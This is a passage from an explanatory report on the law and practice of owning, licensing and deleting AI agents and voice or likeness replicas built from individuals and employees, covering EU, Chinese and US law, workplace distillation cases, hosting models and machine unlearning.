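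Olson, a lawyer, describes the Danish approach as a way for individuals to get material taken down. The intellectual property firm Dennemeyer explains that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report content they consider illegal. Once a country makes unauthorised imitation illegal in itself, the person imitated can report it without showing that it is defamatory or fraudulent. But EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, points out that large platforms would only have to block the material within Denmark.

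### Messages and profiles under EU data law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the text-based parts of an agent that likeness laws miss. It applies to any information about an identifiable living person, such as a face in a video or a line in a memory store. It gives Mira rights against the organisations that control that information, but doesn't make her its owner.

The right of access entitles Mira to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including conclusions it has drawn. The right to portability lets her take data away in a machine-readable form, or have it sent directly to another provider where technically feasible. It covers only data that she provided and that the company processes automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. European regulators count records of her activity as data she provided, but not what the company has inferred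 from them. If Mira left a chatbot, she could expect her transcripts in a portable file. She could also ask to see the profile built from them, but the company might not have to provide it in a form another chatbot could load. Neither right clearly entitles her to an adapter.

Her clients have the same rights against her. One of them could ask her to erase his messages, and she would often have to comply unless she had a good reason to keep them, such as a legal claim. If she had already passed them to the software company, she would also have to tell it about the erasure, unless that proved impossible or took disproportionate effort. The client might have a claim over the adapter as well as the archive, because the EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. They said its anonymity depends partly on how likely it is that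 somebody could extract the data.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. This exemption would probably cover Mira if she asked her agent to find a friend's new address in old messages. It wouldn't cover searching client messages for work, and it certainly wouldn't cover selling either set of messages. In 2003, the EU's highest court read the exemption narrowly, holding that a Swedish church volunteer couldn't rely on it after she put details about her colleagues on a public web page. The exemption protects only the private user. Someone who let ChatGPT search their Apple messages might be exempt, but OpenAI would still have to comply for its own processing.

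Mira needs a lawful basis to use a client's messages, such as the client's consent or a legitimate interest that the client's own interests don't outweigh. She can fairly easily justify searching the archive to help that client, but not selling it to a competitor's software team. The GDPR doesn't cover clients who have died, though member states can make their own rules about the dead.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to disclose, and the main rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Anyone who uses a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, but the duty to tell users they are talking to AI also applies to text agents. The consultancy would have to make sure its clients knew they weren't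 typing to Mira, but the Act wouldn't require it to tell them whether she had agreed to the imitation, and disclosure wouldn't count as her permission.

### China's personality rights

Under Article 992 of China's Civil Code, nobody may give up, transfer or inherit personality rights, which include the right to one's portrait. Article 993 lets people license the use of their name or portrait, and Article 1023 extends the portrait rules to the voice as far as they fit. Mira could therefore license her voice in China but not sell the right to it. If the parties disagreed about an unclear term in the licence, a court would interpret it in her favour. If the licence had no end date, she could end it at any time with reasonable notice.

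In 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to an AI voice. A voice actor had made recordings for a company, which owned the copyright in them and gave them to a software firm to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings didn't include permission to clone the voice, and awarded the actor 250,000 yuan, about $35,000 at the time. The ruling matters for any speech company that keeps a customer's samples, because copyright in the samples and rights in the voice can belong to different people.

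Other Chinese rules regulate the services. Since January 2023, providers of tools that edit faces or voices have had to remind users to notify the person being edited and get their separate consent. Labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025. In April 2026, the internet regulator published draft rules on "digital humans", which would require clear labels and forbid building one from someone's personal information without consent. The draft isn't binding, so a company planning such a service in China should check for a final version and comply with the Civil Code in the meantime.

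China also protects the dead without making their rights inheritable. A dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name or portrait, and other close relatives can sue if none of them is alive. Zhang Xuefeng's family might therefore object to a clone of his voice or the use of his portrait. They would have a much weaker claim against a text file that listed his published advice and was not presented as him.

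### Whether a persona should be property

Jurcys and Fenwick want the law to go further and give people the ultimate rights over their digital twins. Ownership is attractive because it binds people who have no contract with the owner. If the bank leaks Mira's voice model, her contract with the bank doesn't bind the person who downloads it, but a property right would. The speech company would also need her permission to keep the model, so she wouldn't have to search its terms of service for a way to get it back.

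American law came to a similar idea through a dispute over baseball cards. In 1953, a federal appeals court held that a player could grant a chewing-gum company an exclusive right to his picture, which the company could enforce against a rival. The court called this the right of publicity. The ruling gave players something valuable to sell, but it also suggested that someone else could come to control a person's public identity.

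Opponents think that is the wrong result for something so closely tied to a person. The American law professor Jennifer Rothman has argued that if publicity rights are ordinary property, creditors and former spouses may be able to claim them. In 2006, Ron Goldman's father asked a California court to give him O. J. Simpson's right of publicity as payment towards the civil judgment against Simpson for Ron's death. The court refused, but an ordinary property right would make such requests harder to resist. The committee's ban on involuntary transfers in the NO FAKES Act directly addresses this problem.

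Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, make a related criticism of Denmark's bill. They support its aim but argue that copyright is the wrong framework for personal identity, because it serves economic and cultural goals by encouraging creative work. A person's face exists without any such encouragement. A deepfake harms the person in it even if they would never have sold their image, so a law that measures the harm in lost licence fees will often miss most of it.

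The two camps disagree less about licences than their language suggests. The NO FAKES Act classifies the right as property but forbids a living person to sell it. China classifies it as a personality right but lets people charge for its use. German courts take a middle course. They let heirs inherit the commercial side of a celebrity's personality, but the personal side can't be sold. The practical differences are greatest after death. Under the American bill, Mira's daughter could sell the right to her mother's voice to the consultancy. In China, she could sue over misuse of the voice but wouldn't inherit the right.

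A right to license a replica, withdraw it and have it deleted would give Mira most of what Jurcys and Fenwick want for her. A right to transfer it permanently is harder to defend. It might bring her a higher price, but she would have to accept whatever the buyer made her voice say, and she could not get the replica back if she changed her mind.

Owning the whole agent would create a different problem, because it contains other people's words. Mira would have power over her clients' confidences, and a buyer would acquire that power. Her judgement raises the same difficulty as her style, since much of it came from colleagues and she has taught it to others. The case for ownership is stronger only for the parts that are plainly hers, such as her voice, her face and her own writing.

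## Agents built from employees

Mira can turn down all three firms because she works for herself and holds her own records. When she was an employee, her employers held most of them, including her code review comments, design documents and office chat messages. Each employer could have built an agent from these records without her help. *Employee distillation* means building an agent from a worker's messages, documents and activity so that it can do parts of the worker's job. The worker rarely gets to set a price for such an agent and may not know it exists.

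### Clones in Chinese offices

Employee distillation became a public controversy in China in the spring of 2026. The engineer Zhou Tianyi, then 24, published COLLEAGUE.SKILL on GitHub on 30 March, according to Hou's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026). He had written the first version in four hours. In the project description, Zhou and colleagues promised to turn "cold goodbyes into warm skills". Young office workers shared the project as a grim joke, and users soon made packages of their bosses, their thesis advisers, Steve Jobs and the Buddha. Zhou was uncomfortable when people began to talk of "refining" colleagues, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026).

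Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that a gaming and media company in Shandong province trained an agent on a former employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits. In a screenshot described in a Chinese press series that Sinocism translated, the agent introduces itself as the former employee's digital avatar and offers to answer questions from his work documents. An anonymous source at the company told Hou that the agent could field routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare slides and send calendar invitations, but wasn't as smart as the man himself. The source also said that he had consented, but Hou doesn't quote him, so the claim comes only from the company's side. The article doesn't mention any payment or any way for him to withdraw.

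In *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han describe the case of Li Yao (a pseudonym), a former video editor. Nearly a year after she resigned, old colleagues told her that the company's new advertisements used her voice. She had worked on several voice-over projects there, and the company had cloned her voice, she says without asking her. Li now spends her evenings looking through short-video advertisements, taking screenshots and reporting the ones that sound like her, but new versions quickly replace those that are deleted. Her legal position is better than most because Chinese law protects a recognisable voice, but she still has to find each advertisement herself.

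Some firms copy a team instead of a person. A software engineer on a team at a cloud provider in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that the team had written its shared experience and security protocols into skills that do the first check of new code. If one of Mira's old employers did this with ten reviewers' comments, her rule about logins would probably end up in the package, but nobody could tell that it was hers.

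### Meta's recording of clicks and keystrokes

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to internal memos seen by Reuters (*Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta named the tool the Model Capability Initiative and ran it in work-related apps and websites. In one memo, Meta explained that its models still struggled with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company would use the data only to train models, never to assess employees' performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. He didn't say which kinds of data it would leave out.

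Unlike the Shandong company, Meta wanted to teach a general model how people use computers, and a record of someone choosing from menus contains little of that person's judgement. Staff still had reason to think the programme might affect their jobs. In a separate memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta was also about to lay off 10% of its workforce.

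At first, workers couldn't opt out. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition, and Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures. Its supporters worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. A Meta engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta paused the programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*. It was still suspended two months later, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and Meta said participation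 would be optional if it resumed. By mid-September, Meta hadn't said whether it had trained any model on the data.

The law on such recording varies widely. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that American federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thought European law would probably prohibit what Meta did. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

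### What employers stand to gain

Employers have good reasons to want some of this knowledge. When an experienced reviewer leaves, the firm may lose the explanation for half of its security rules, and her replacement may repeat the firm's past mistakes. An agent that can explain the rules saves time for the remaining staff and makes the firm less vulnerable when someone falls ill or leaves at short notice. The firm also paid for the time she spent writing the documents. Companies have long turned their staff's experience into manuals, and few people think a departing worker should be able to take the manual away or charge the firm for using it.

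Her colleagues may benefit too. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes customer service software that learns from a company's best performers and passes their methods on to less skilled staff. Such knowledge can be very valuable even to a firm that has good general models. *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), a Financial Times column published in The Straits Times, reports that the investment firm Bridgewater asked language models to pick out news that mattered to its investment decisions. General models were right about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. A smaller model that Bridgewater trained with its own experts was right about 85% of the time.

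These arguments are better reasons for copying a procedure than for copying a person. The Shandong company could have built an agent that organised spreadsheets the way its former employee did without using his name, presenting the agent as him or training it on his chats. Even with a copy, the firm still needs people to notice when the old rules stop working.

### General skill and the employer's secrets

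American law gives an employer most of what a worker produces on the job. The Restatement of Unfair Competition, a summary of case law that judges often follow, assigns valuable information to the employer if it is "the product of an employee's assigned duties", even when it comes from the employee's own knowledge or skill (quoted in Murphy, 2021, *How Can A Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?*).

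The main exception covers a worker's general skill, knowledge and experience, which no employer can claim as a trade secret. Courts have no formula for separating this general knowledge from trade secrets. They consider factors such as how widely people in the trade know the information, how specific it is to one employer's business, and whether the worker knew it before taking the job.

| From Mira's time at the company | Can she use it in her own agent? | Can the company use it in an agent built from her? |
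|---|---|---|
| Her habit of checking logins first | Yes, as general skill | Yes |
| Her written review comments | Usually the general ideas, but not the wording | Yes, because it owns the copyright |
| A confidential list of faults in the company's system | No | Yes |
| A message to a colleague about her divorce | Yes, if she leaves out the colleague's words | Often, though in the EU or China it would probably need her consent |

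The exception for general skill lets Mira take her habits to a new job, but it doesn't require the company to stop using them. This hardly mattered when a firm could keep only what a departing worker had written down or taught to others. Now a program can search years of her comments for habits she never wrote down as rules, and the company can keep using them after she leaves.

Distillation could also make it harder for Mira to rely on the exception. Once the company has a confidential file of review rules, its lawyers can compare the file with her new agent and ask her to explain every match. Most of the rules may be ordinary professional knowledge, but she would have to show that, perhaps one rule at a time.

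Murphy proposes treating everything employees generate in their work as part of their general skill, so that a former employer couldn't use trade secret law to stop them from reusing it, whatever their contract said. Employers would keep their patents and registered copyrights, and Murphy expects some to sue for breach of contract or computer misuse instead. His proposal would let Mira put the confidential list of faults in her agent. That goes too far if the company is still running the faulty system, because a leaked copy of the agent would help attackers. The proposal also wouldn't stop the company from using its own copy of her.

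### When copyright and secrecy point to different owners

Under both copyright and trade secret law, the employer usually owns work done in the office, but ownership of something a worker makes at home can differ between the two. Charles Tait Graves, an American lawyer, compares them in an article about employees who prepare a new venture before they resign.

An employer owns the copyright in what an employee creates within the scope of the job. To decide whether work falls within that scope, American courts ask whether the employer hired her to do that kind of work, whether she did it substantially within working hours and at the workplace, and whether she did it at least partly to serve the employer. A separate clause in the employment contract usually covers trade secrets and inventions, and it can cover much more than the copyright rule does. Under California's statute, an employer can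 use such a clause to claim an employee's creation on any one of six grounds, including use of the company's time or equipment and a connection with the company's current business or planned research.

Suppose Mira, whose job is reviewing payments code, spends her weekends writing a guide to testing medical devices, on her own laptop, for a business she hopes to start. The copyright is probably hers, because the company didn't hire her to write about medical devices and she wasn't writing for its benefit. But if another department is developing a heart monitor, the company could argue that the guide relates to its business and that it owns the secret methods inside. Mira may never have heard of the monitor. Graves found no reported case that settles whether her not knowing matters, though a federal court in California held in 2007 that the statute isn't limited to the employee's own department.

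In 1992, the trial judge in *Avtec Systems v. Peiffer*, a case about satellite software, held that an employee owned the copyright in a program he had written largely in his own time, but that his employer had a trade secret in it. An appeals court set the decision aside in 1994, partly because a copyright owner is free to publish the work, and publication would destroy the secret. Graves concludes that when an employee owns the copyright, the employer's trade secret claim to the same work should fail.

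This helps a worker who builds a personal agent in the evenings, but only if she keeps it clearly separate from her job. Graves points out that many people now use one laptop for work and personal projects, and he found no court that had decided whether a weekend project on a company laptop counts as using the employer's resources. Anyone who hopes to own such an agent should build it on their own computer and account, using records that don't belong to the employer.

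### Yang Chen's "rights mirage"

Yang Chen, who teaches law at City University of Hong Kong, argues in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (2026) that workers seem to have many legal protections against distillation but have little real control. Chen calls this a "rights mirage" and finds gaps in each body of law that a worker might turn to.

According to Chen, privacy law regulates only narrow forms of intrusive collection. A hidden camera in a changing room would clearly violate it, but Mira's review comments were already on her employer's system, so nobody had to intrude to get them. Data protection law covers more but is fragmented. California's privacy statute covers data about employees, while many other American states' laws mainly protect consumers, according to SHRM's *Protecting Digital Personas*.

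Copyright often favours the employer, and so do trade secret rules, despite their exception for general skill. The right of publicity seldom covers an ordinary working identity. Unlike a singer's voice, the way Mira reviews code is recognisable only to people who have worked with her. That leaves contract law, which Chen says "converts structural inequality into formal consent". A job applicant who needs the salary will sign a clause about AI training along with everything else, and the employer can later use her signature as proof that she agreed.

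The argument fits American office workers best. European workers have stronger data rights, and regulators there doubt that an employee can freely consent to an employer's request, so signed consent carries less weight. Chinese workers also have considerable rights on paper. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets an employer process staff data without consent when this is necessary for managing them, but the Beijing lawyer Song Xiaoran told Caixin that AI training goes beyond normal management and needs explicit authorisation. Yu Zehui, another Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that a clause giving the company all "work products" doesn't automatically let it use someone's personal information or personality traits indefinitely for AI training.

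Even strong rights are of little use to a worker who can't show that anyone has violated them. Yu says that companies rarely admit to training on a particular employee's data. Former employees lose access to internal systems, so they can usually judge only from the agent's output. Li Yao could hear her own voice in a public advertisement, but Mira might never find out if her old employer ran a text agent based on her on its internal network. Yu adds that the few people who win such cases are usually celebrities, and that their compensation is often far less than their legal costs.

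### Hollow documents and hidden knowledge

Some workers have responded by giving their employers worse material. Within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL's spread, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. Workers who have to submit a document for AI training can run it through the tool, which removes the useful knowledge, keeps the document looking professional and saves the original privately. The tool attracted more than 4 million views in four days. When China Daily tried it on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, the tool changed the advice to say that an opening can take different forms depending on the desired effect.

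A related tool, keep-a-hand.skill, separates standard procedures, which the worker gives to the company, from judgement and creativity, which the worker keeps. It requires less deception, but neither tool affects records the employer already has. If Mira had submitted a hollow checklist, a program could still have recovered much of the real one from her old review comments.

Deng's tool also carries a legal risk, because the private backup may contain the employer's secrets. A worker who keeps the backup after leaving could face the kind of lawsuit that Murphy wants to limit. The tool may also harm colleagues, since a new engineer who follows a security guide stripped of key details could miss a fault that its author knew about.

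Workers can hold back knowledge without any special software. In an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, one group of American workers watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from workplace records. A control group saw similar examples of what AI can do but did not get that explanation. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that in the March 2026 version, with 971 participants, 41% of the informed group refused a $10 bonus to let AI train on their earlier survey answers, compared with 25% of the control group. These participants earned money by answering surveys, so they were deciding whether to help automate their own side job. The experiment is weaker evidence about what people would hide from a main employer, whose records they control less and whose reaction they might fear.

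Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how withholding knowledge affects a firm. In the model, a firm employs several workers over two periods. The knowledge they reveal in the first period trains an AI system, which can do some of the work of an unfilled post in the second. The firm then depends less on each worker and can pay them less. Workers who don't expect this share everything, and the firm keeps the gains, but those who do expect it hold back, which lowers output immediately and makes the AI worse later. Under some conditions, the firm ends up poorer than if the AI had never existed, and would do better to promise not to train on its workers' data, provided they believed the promise.

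Yang Chen expects further harms, including less sharing between colleagues and less investment in skills. If Mira knew that every explanation she typed could train her replacement, she might explain things only in person, and a trainee in another city would learn less from her.

### Notice, limits, payment and bargaining

Chen proposes safeguards for distillation rather than a ban: notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, make similar proposals and add that it must be possible to trace who is responsible when the agent does harm.

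Notice is the cheapest of these, and the others depend on it, since nobody can refuse or charge for a use they don't know about. But the experiment by Cullen and colleagues suggests that notice on its own would lead workers to share less. This gives firms a reason not to tell workers, which is a good argument for making notice compulsory. The finding is also a reason to combine notice with terms workers would accept.

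Limits on use could prevent much of the harm with little burden on the employer. Sensible limits would confine the agent to work records, leave out the person's name and manner, and set a date for checking or deleting the package. Removing the name also makes responsibility clearer. If the Shandong agent gives a client bad advice, its greeting may lead the client to blame a man who no longer works there and can't correct the advice. China's draft rules on digital humans take a broader approach and, as Qian and Yu explain, would divide duties such as disclosure and content review among technology providers, service providers, users and platforms.

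Paying workers for continued use of their skills addresses a different complaint, that the firm profits from a skill long after it stops paying the person. Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants to explore "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their extracted skills create. The main difficulty is measuring that value. An employer can count how often an agent loads a package drawn from one person, but nobody can say how much one worker's clicks improved a model trained on thousands of people. A fee per use could work in Shandong, while a flat payment to everyone recorded would work better at Meta.

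Two Chinese professors disagree about how much of a worker's knowledge a company should have to pay for. In *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护* (刘, 2026), an article from China Youth Daily, Fan Wei of Capital University of Economics and Business says that tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, should in principle belong to the worker. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let the company make reasonable use of it if it came mainly from the worker's core duties and the company's resources, but would require consent and payment for what reflects the worker's individual traits and creativity. Chen's approach seems fairer to both sides but would be hard to apply to Mira's rule about logins, which came from her duties, her colleagues and her own caution.

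Individual payment has another weakness. Among the workers whom Cullen and colleagues asked in their 2025 draft, 70% favoured a right to sell their own work data, and in the model this gives people a reason to share what they know. But much of what colleagues know overlaps. Suppose that an agent trained on either Mira's records or a colleague's could do work worth $60,000 a year, and one trained on both could do work worth $80,000. If Mira alone refuses to sell, the firm loses only

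$80,000 − $60,000 = $20,000

If they split that amount equally, she gets $10,000. Her colleague is in the same position, so together they receive $20,000. If the two workers refuse jointly, the firm stands to lose the full $80,000, so an equal split with the firm gives them $40,000. This simplified example leaves out wages, which also matter because each person's sale makes it easier for the firm to do without the others. In the model, collective ownership leaves both workers and firm better off than they would be without AI. But the model assumes that a union has no internal conflicts, and workers with rare knowledge might do better alone. For example, if only Mira understands the oldest part of the payments system, nobody else's records can replace hers.

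Some institutions for collective bargaining already exist. German works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. The Canadian lawyer Andrew Bratt notes that introducing a digital twin of an employee may count as technological change under a collective agreement, which could oblige the employer to notify, consult or bargain with the union. Actors have gone furthest, with a 2023 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the film and television studios that requires consent for digital replicas. If a studio uses a replica in a performer's place in the same production, it must generally pay the performer for the days they would have worked. That formula is harder to apply to an agent that answers a hundred small questions a day, but a union could still negotiate a fee for each year of use.

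Caixin reported in May that a court in Hangzhou, China, had ruled that a company couldn't use AI as grounds to cut an employee's pay by 40% and then dismiss them. The court awarded the employee 261,000 yuan, about $38,300. The ruling makes it more expensive to replace a worker with AI, but it doesn't decide who owns what the AI learned from that worker.

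## How a licence is enforced and ended

Mira could license her review rules to the bank for two years, but a text file doesn't stop working when its licence runs out. Unless she hosts the agent and can switch it off, she must trust the bank to delete the files or be ready to sue.

### Hosted access and handed-over copies

With hosted access, the bank's software sends code to Mira's server with a secret key that identifies the bank. The server checks the key, runs the agent, returns the agent's comments and adds one to the bank's review count. Mira can charge per review, refuse requests above a monthly limit and cancel the key on the last day of the licence. The bank could still resell the service by passing other firms' code through its key, and Mira might notice only an increase in requests.

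If Mira hands the bank a copy, the bank installs the skill package on its own machines. The package doesn't count uses or report them to Mira, so she has to charge a flat fee or rely on the bank's usage figures, perhaps with a right to audit them.

| | Hosted access | Handed-over copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient holds | A key, and every answer it has received | The files or weights |
| Metering and payment | Mira's server counts; she charges per use or per month | A flat fee, or a fee based on the recipient's own count |
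| What stops resale | The key, usage limits and the contract | The contract, and perhaps hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
| The last day | Mira cancels the key; the recipient keeps the old answers | The recipient has to delete the files, and Mira can't see whether it has |

Hosting suits Mira better than it suits the bank, which would have to send unreleased payment code to a one-woman business. The bank's reviews would also stop whenever her server failed. A cautious bank might ask her to leave a copy of the AI agent with an escrow agent, a third party who would release it to the bank if she went out of business.

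Some processors offer a compromise because they can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't normally read. Mira could encrypt the package and have her server release the decryption key only to such a machine, and only during the licence. The bank could then keep its code in its own building without being able to read her rules. However, in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine could defeat this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. Since the bank would own the machine, the protection would prevent casual copying but not a determined attempt.

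### Services that host experts

Delphi hosts chatbots of experts and lets those experts charge for conversations. Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025) lists its prices as of June 2025. A free account could learn from 100,000 words and chat only in text, while paid accounts cost $79, $399 or $2,499 a month. FutureParty's *Delphi Programs Expert “Digital Minds”* reports that experts choose when users have to start paying and keep roughly 85% of the proceeds. If Mira charged $20 a session, she would keep about $17 and need about 24 sessions a month to cover the $399 plan.

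Delphi's *What is a clone* (2024) describes a clone as "owned and controlled by the person it represents". In *Digital Identity Protection* (2024), Delphi co-founder Dara Ladjevardian says that owners can review their clone's conversations and decide who has access to it, and that Delphi can delete all the associated data on request. He also promises that Delphi doesn't use creators' data to train "external models", which leaves open whether it trains shared models of its own on that data.

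Ladjevardian doesn't offer owners a working copy of the clone to run elsewhere. Ownership here seems to mean control over access and a right to deletion, which is useful but less than most people would expect. His post also advertises a top tier with "lifetime licensing" to protect a person's likeness. A subscription can't create a right that the law doesn't provide, so a customer should ask what the licence covers and whose lifetime it means. Both posts date from 2024, and Mira should rely only on the contract she is asked to sign.

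Smaller services divide ownership more explicitly. Refracted Cortex's *Terms of Service* give the customer the profile, memory files, session logs and customisations, while the vendor keeps the templates and the base modules that shape the agent's behaviour. A customer could therefore take her own text elsewhere but would need the vendor's agreement to license the whole agent to a bank.

People who pay to consult an expert's digital twin also risk losing access to it. Menthra's *Terms of Service*, for a platform that hosts such twins, let experts stop at any time and don't guarantee that any particular expert will remain available. These terms protect the expert's freedom to withdraw, but a client who had come to depend on the twin would need a separate promise of notice before it was withdrawn.

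Reading such terms properly takes time, and most people who make a clone have no team to do it for them. In Pioneers of AI's *The making of an AI clone*, the AI scientist Rana el Kaliouby recalls that her team needed two or three weeks to get comfortable with the terms of Wisely, which built an interactive copy of her from her memoir and interviews.

### Voice marketplaces

ElevenLabs, a speech company, lets people put a clone of their voice in a public library and earn money when others use it. Its *Voice Library Addendum* allows those users to generate new speech with the voice. An older copy of the addendum excludes residents of Illinois, presumably because of the state's strict law on biometric data.

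On ElevenLabs, a seller can withdraw a voice, but customers who have already added it to their accounts keep access for a notice period the seller chose in advance, such as 30 days, which gives them time to move to another voice. ElevenLabs may pay a higher rate to sellers who choose a longer period. This is a fair trade if the seller understands it, since a company won't build a training course around a voice that could be withdrawn without notice. ACE Studio's *Voice Library Addendum* has a similar notice period and adds that leaving doesn't affect rights already licensed.

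Natalie Monbiot, a media strategist who works with Wisely, told Pioneers of AI that her voice on ElevenLabs earns her $20 or $30 in some months. She thinks it probably appears in an advertisement but doesn't know who uses it. She could raise its value by committing it for a year. She said sellers on avatar platforms generally can't choose where their likeness appears and rely on the platform's bans on uses such as gambling, political content and sexually explicit material.

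Withdrawing a voice from ElevenLabs's library may not end the company's own rights. Terms.Law's *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say*, an outside reading of the contract, describes a perpetual and irrevocable licence to train models on a user's voice. By that account, ElevenLabs deletes the recordings after three years of inactivity but permanently keeps the models made from them, and it promises not to sell the voice as a standalone product without permission. Anyone about to upload a voice should check those clauses in the current terms.

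Famous people get better conditions. In a separate marketplace for well-known voices, rights holders approve every commercial use in advance, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*. The buyer submits a request, agrees terms with the rights holder and receives the finished result, so the voice model stays with ElevenLabs. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* lists Thomas Edison, Mark Twain and Amelia Earhart among the voices in the catalogue. Approving each use is practical for a licence that brings in thousands of dollars, but hardly for one that brings in $20 a month.

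The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated different terms for models that combine many voices. Under its published contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2024), the developer owns the technology it builds from performers' recordings, and each performer gives up any claim to own the model in exchange for a share of the revenue. This makes sense for a model in which no single voice can be separated from the rest.

### The Khaby Lame deal

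The most valuable likeness deal announced so far may never have closed. In January 2026, Khaby Lame, who has more than 160 million followers on TikTok, agreed to sell his company, Step Distinctive Limited, to Rich Sparkle Holdings, a small Hong Kong printing firm. The announced price was $975 million, all in Rich Sparkle shares. According to a company press release carried by LianaPress, Lame had authorised the use of his face, voice and "behavioral models" for an AI twin. Rich Sparkle would have had exclusive use of the twin for 36 months, mainly to sell products in live streams. It predicted sales of $4 billion.

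In spring 2026, an outsider couldn't tell whether Rich Sparkle Holdings held any rights in Khaby Lame's AI twin. The company had called the deal "completed", and early coverage treated the sale as done, including *Khaby Lame sells his image rights to create AI-powered digital twins* (2026) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. But in its filing of 31 March, Rich Sparkle described the deal as still dependent on an investigation of the business and approval from the stock exchange, according to TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out*. Shopifreaks' *TikTok star Khaby Lame’s $975M merger deal with Rich Sparkle Holdings* (2026) reports that, under the terms in an earlier filing, the agreement would be void if its conditions weren't met by 28 February. Tubefilter (2026) found no filing showing that the deal had closed.

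By then the shares had fallen from about $150 to $8.52, and several large brokerages had restricted trading in them. Some people TheWrap interviewed suspected a scheme to push up the share price, though they doubted that Lame knew of one. Neither side responded to TheWrap's questions.

The form of payment should have worried Lame's advisers even without the fall. At $8.52 a share, Rich Sparkle's market value of $124 million implies about 14.6 million shares, and the deal promised Lame 75 million new ones. He would have owned

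75 / (75 + 14.6) ≈ 84%

of a company whose main asset was his own business. In other words, he would have paid himself, mostly with something he already had. The lawyer Edward Klaris advised creators to ask for guaranteed minimum royalties instead. Mira should also keep her files and voice recordings until the first payment arrives, because a deal that collapses doesn't return data she has already sent.

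### How control moves to the platform

*Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) follows a consumer replica from sign-up to deletion and argues that control shifts from the user to the platform at each stage. At sign-up, the user has real power because the platform needs her recordings and her consent. The platform then trains and keeps the replica, and decides which outputs to block, what each subscription allows and when to raise the price. At the avatar company Synthesia, for example, the customer's plan determines what an avatar may say about subjects such as law or news.

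Leaving the platform becomes harder as the user comes to rely on her replica. She can usually export the audio or video it has produced but can't move the trained replica to a competitor. If she agreed at sign-up to let the platform train its general models on her data, Binker Cosen finds that in many cases she can't withdraw that permission without giving up the replica.

She also has no good way to check what happens after she withdraws. Platforms often verify consent carefully, and Synthesia requires a live recording from the person in the footage, but users have no comparable way to verify deletion. The replica disappears from her account, but she can't see whether her data still shapes another model. If she sues, she needs evidence from the company's internal systems, and American courts generally let her demand it only after her claim has survived an early motion to dismiss. Binker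 Cosen concludes that revocable consent works "less as a technical guarantee than as a promise".

This is a lawyer's analysis of how such services work, and it doesn't measure how often platforms break their promises. It also applies better to voices and avatars than to text. Mira can keep her own copy of a skill package and load it into another agent, so she depends much less on a host. European users are also somewhat better off, because a data protection authority can demand records that an individual could never obtain. But nobody outside the company can routinely verify deletion, which is what Mira would need.

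### Deleting an agent part by part

A skill package is the easiest part to delete, as long as the recipient also deletes its archived versions and backups. But the bank may have pasted Mira's rules into its own manuals, so the licence should specify whether those passages must also be deleted.

Purging a memory store also means finding any notes an agent has derived from it. This is manageable if each note lists the records it came from. Otherwise, somebody has to search for the notes.

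An adapter kept in its own file is easy to remove, but engineers often merge it into the base model so that the model runs faster. They add the adapter's weights, BA, to the base model's weights, W, and save only the result, W′ = W + BA (scaling factor omitted). The recipient can undo the merge by subtracting BA or by going back to a clean copy of the base model. But if the recipient has since trained the merged model on other material, subtracting Mira's adapter no longer produces the model that would have existed without her, because the later training built on her corrections.

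The hardest case is a model whose shared weights learned from many people at once, as Meta planned with its employees' clicks. The company can't find Mira's part and delete it. It needs *machine unlearning*, a set of methods for removing the influence of particular training data. In the strict definition, if *A* is the training procedure, *D* all the data and *F* the part to forget, unlearning should produce the same range of models as

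A(D without F)

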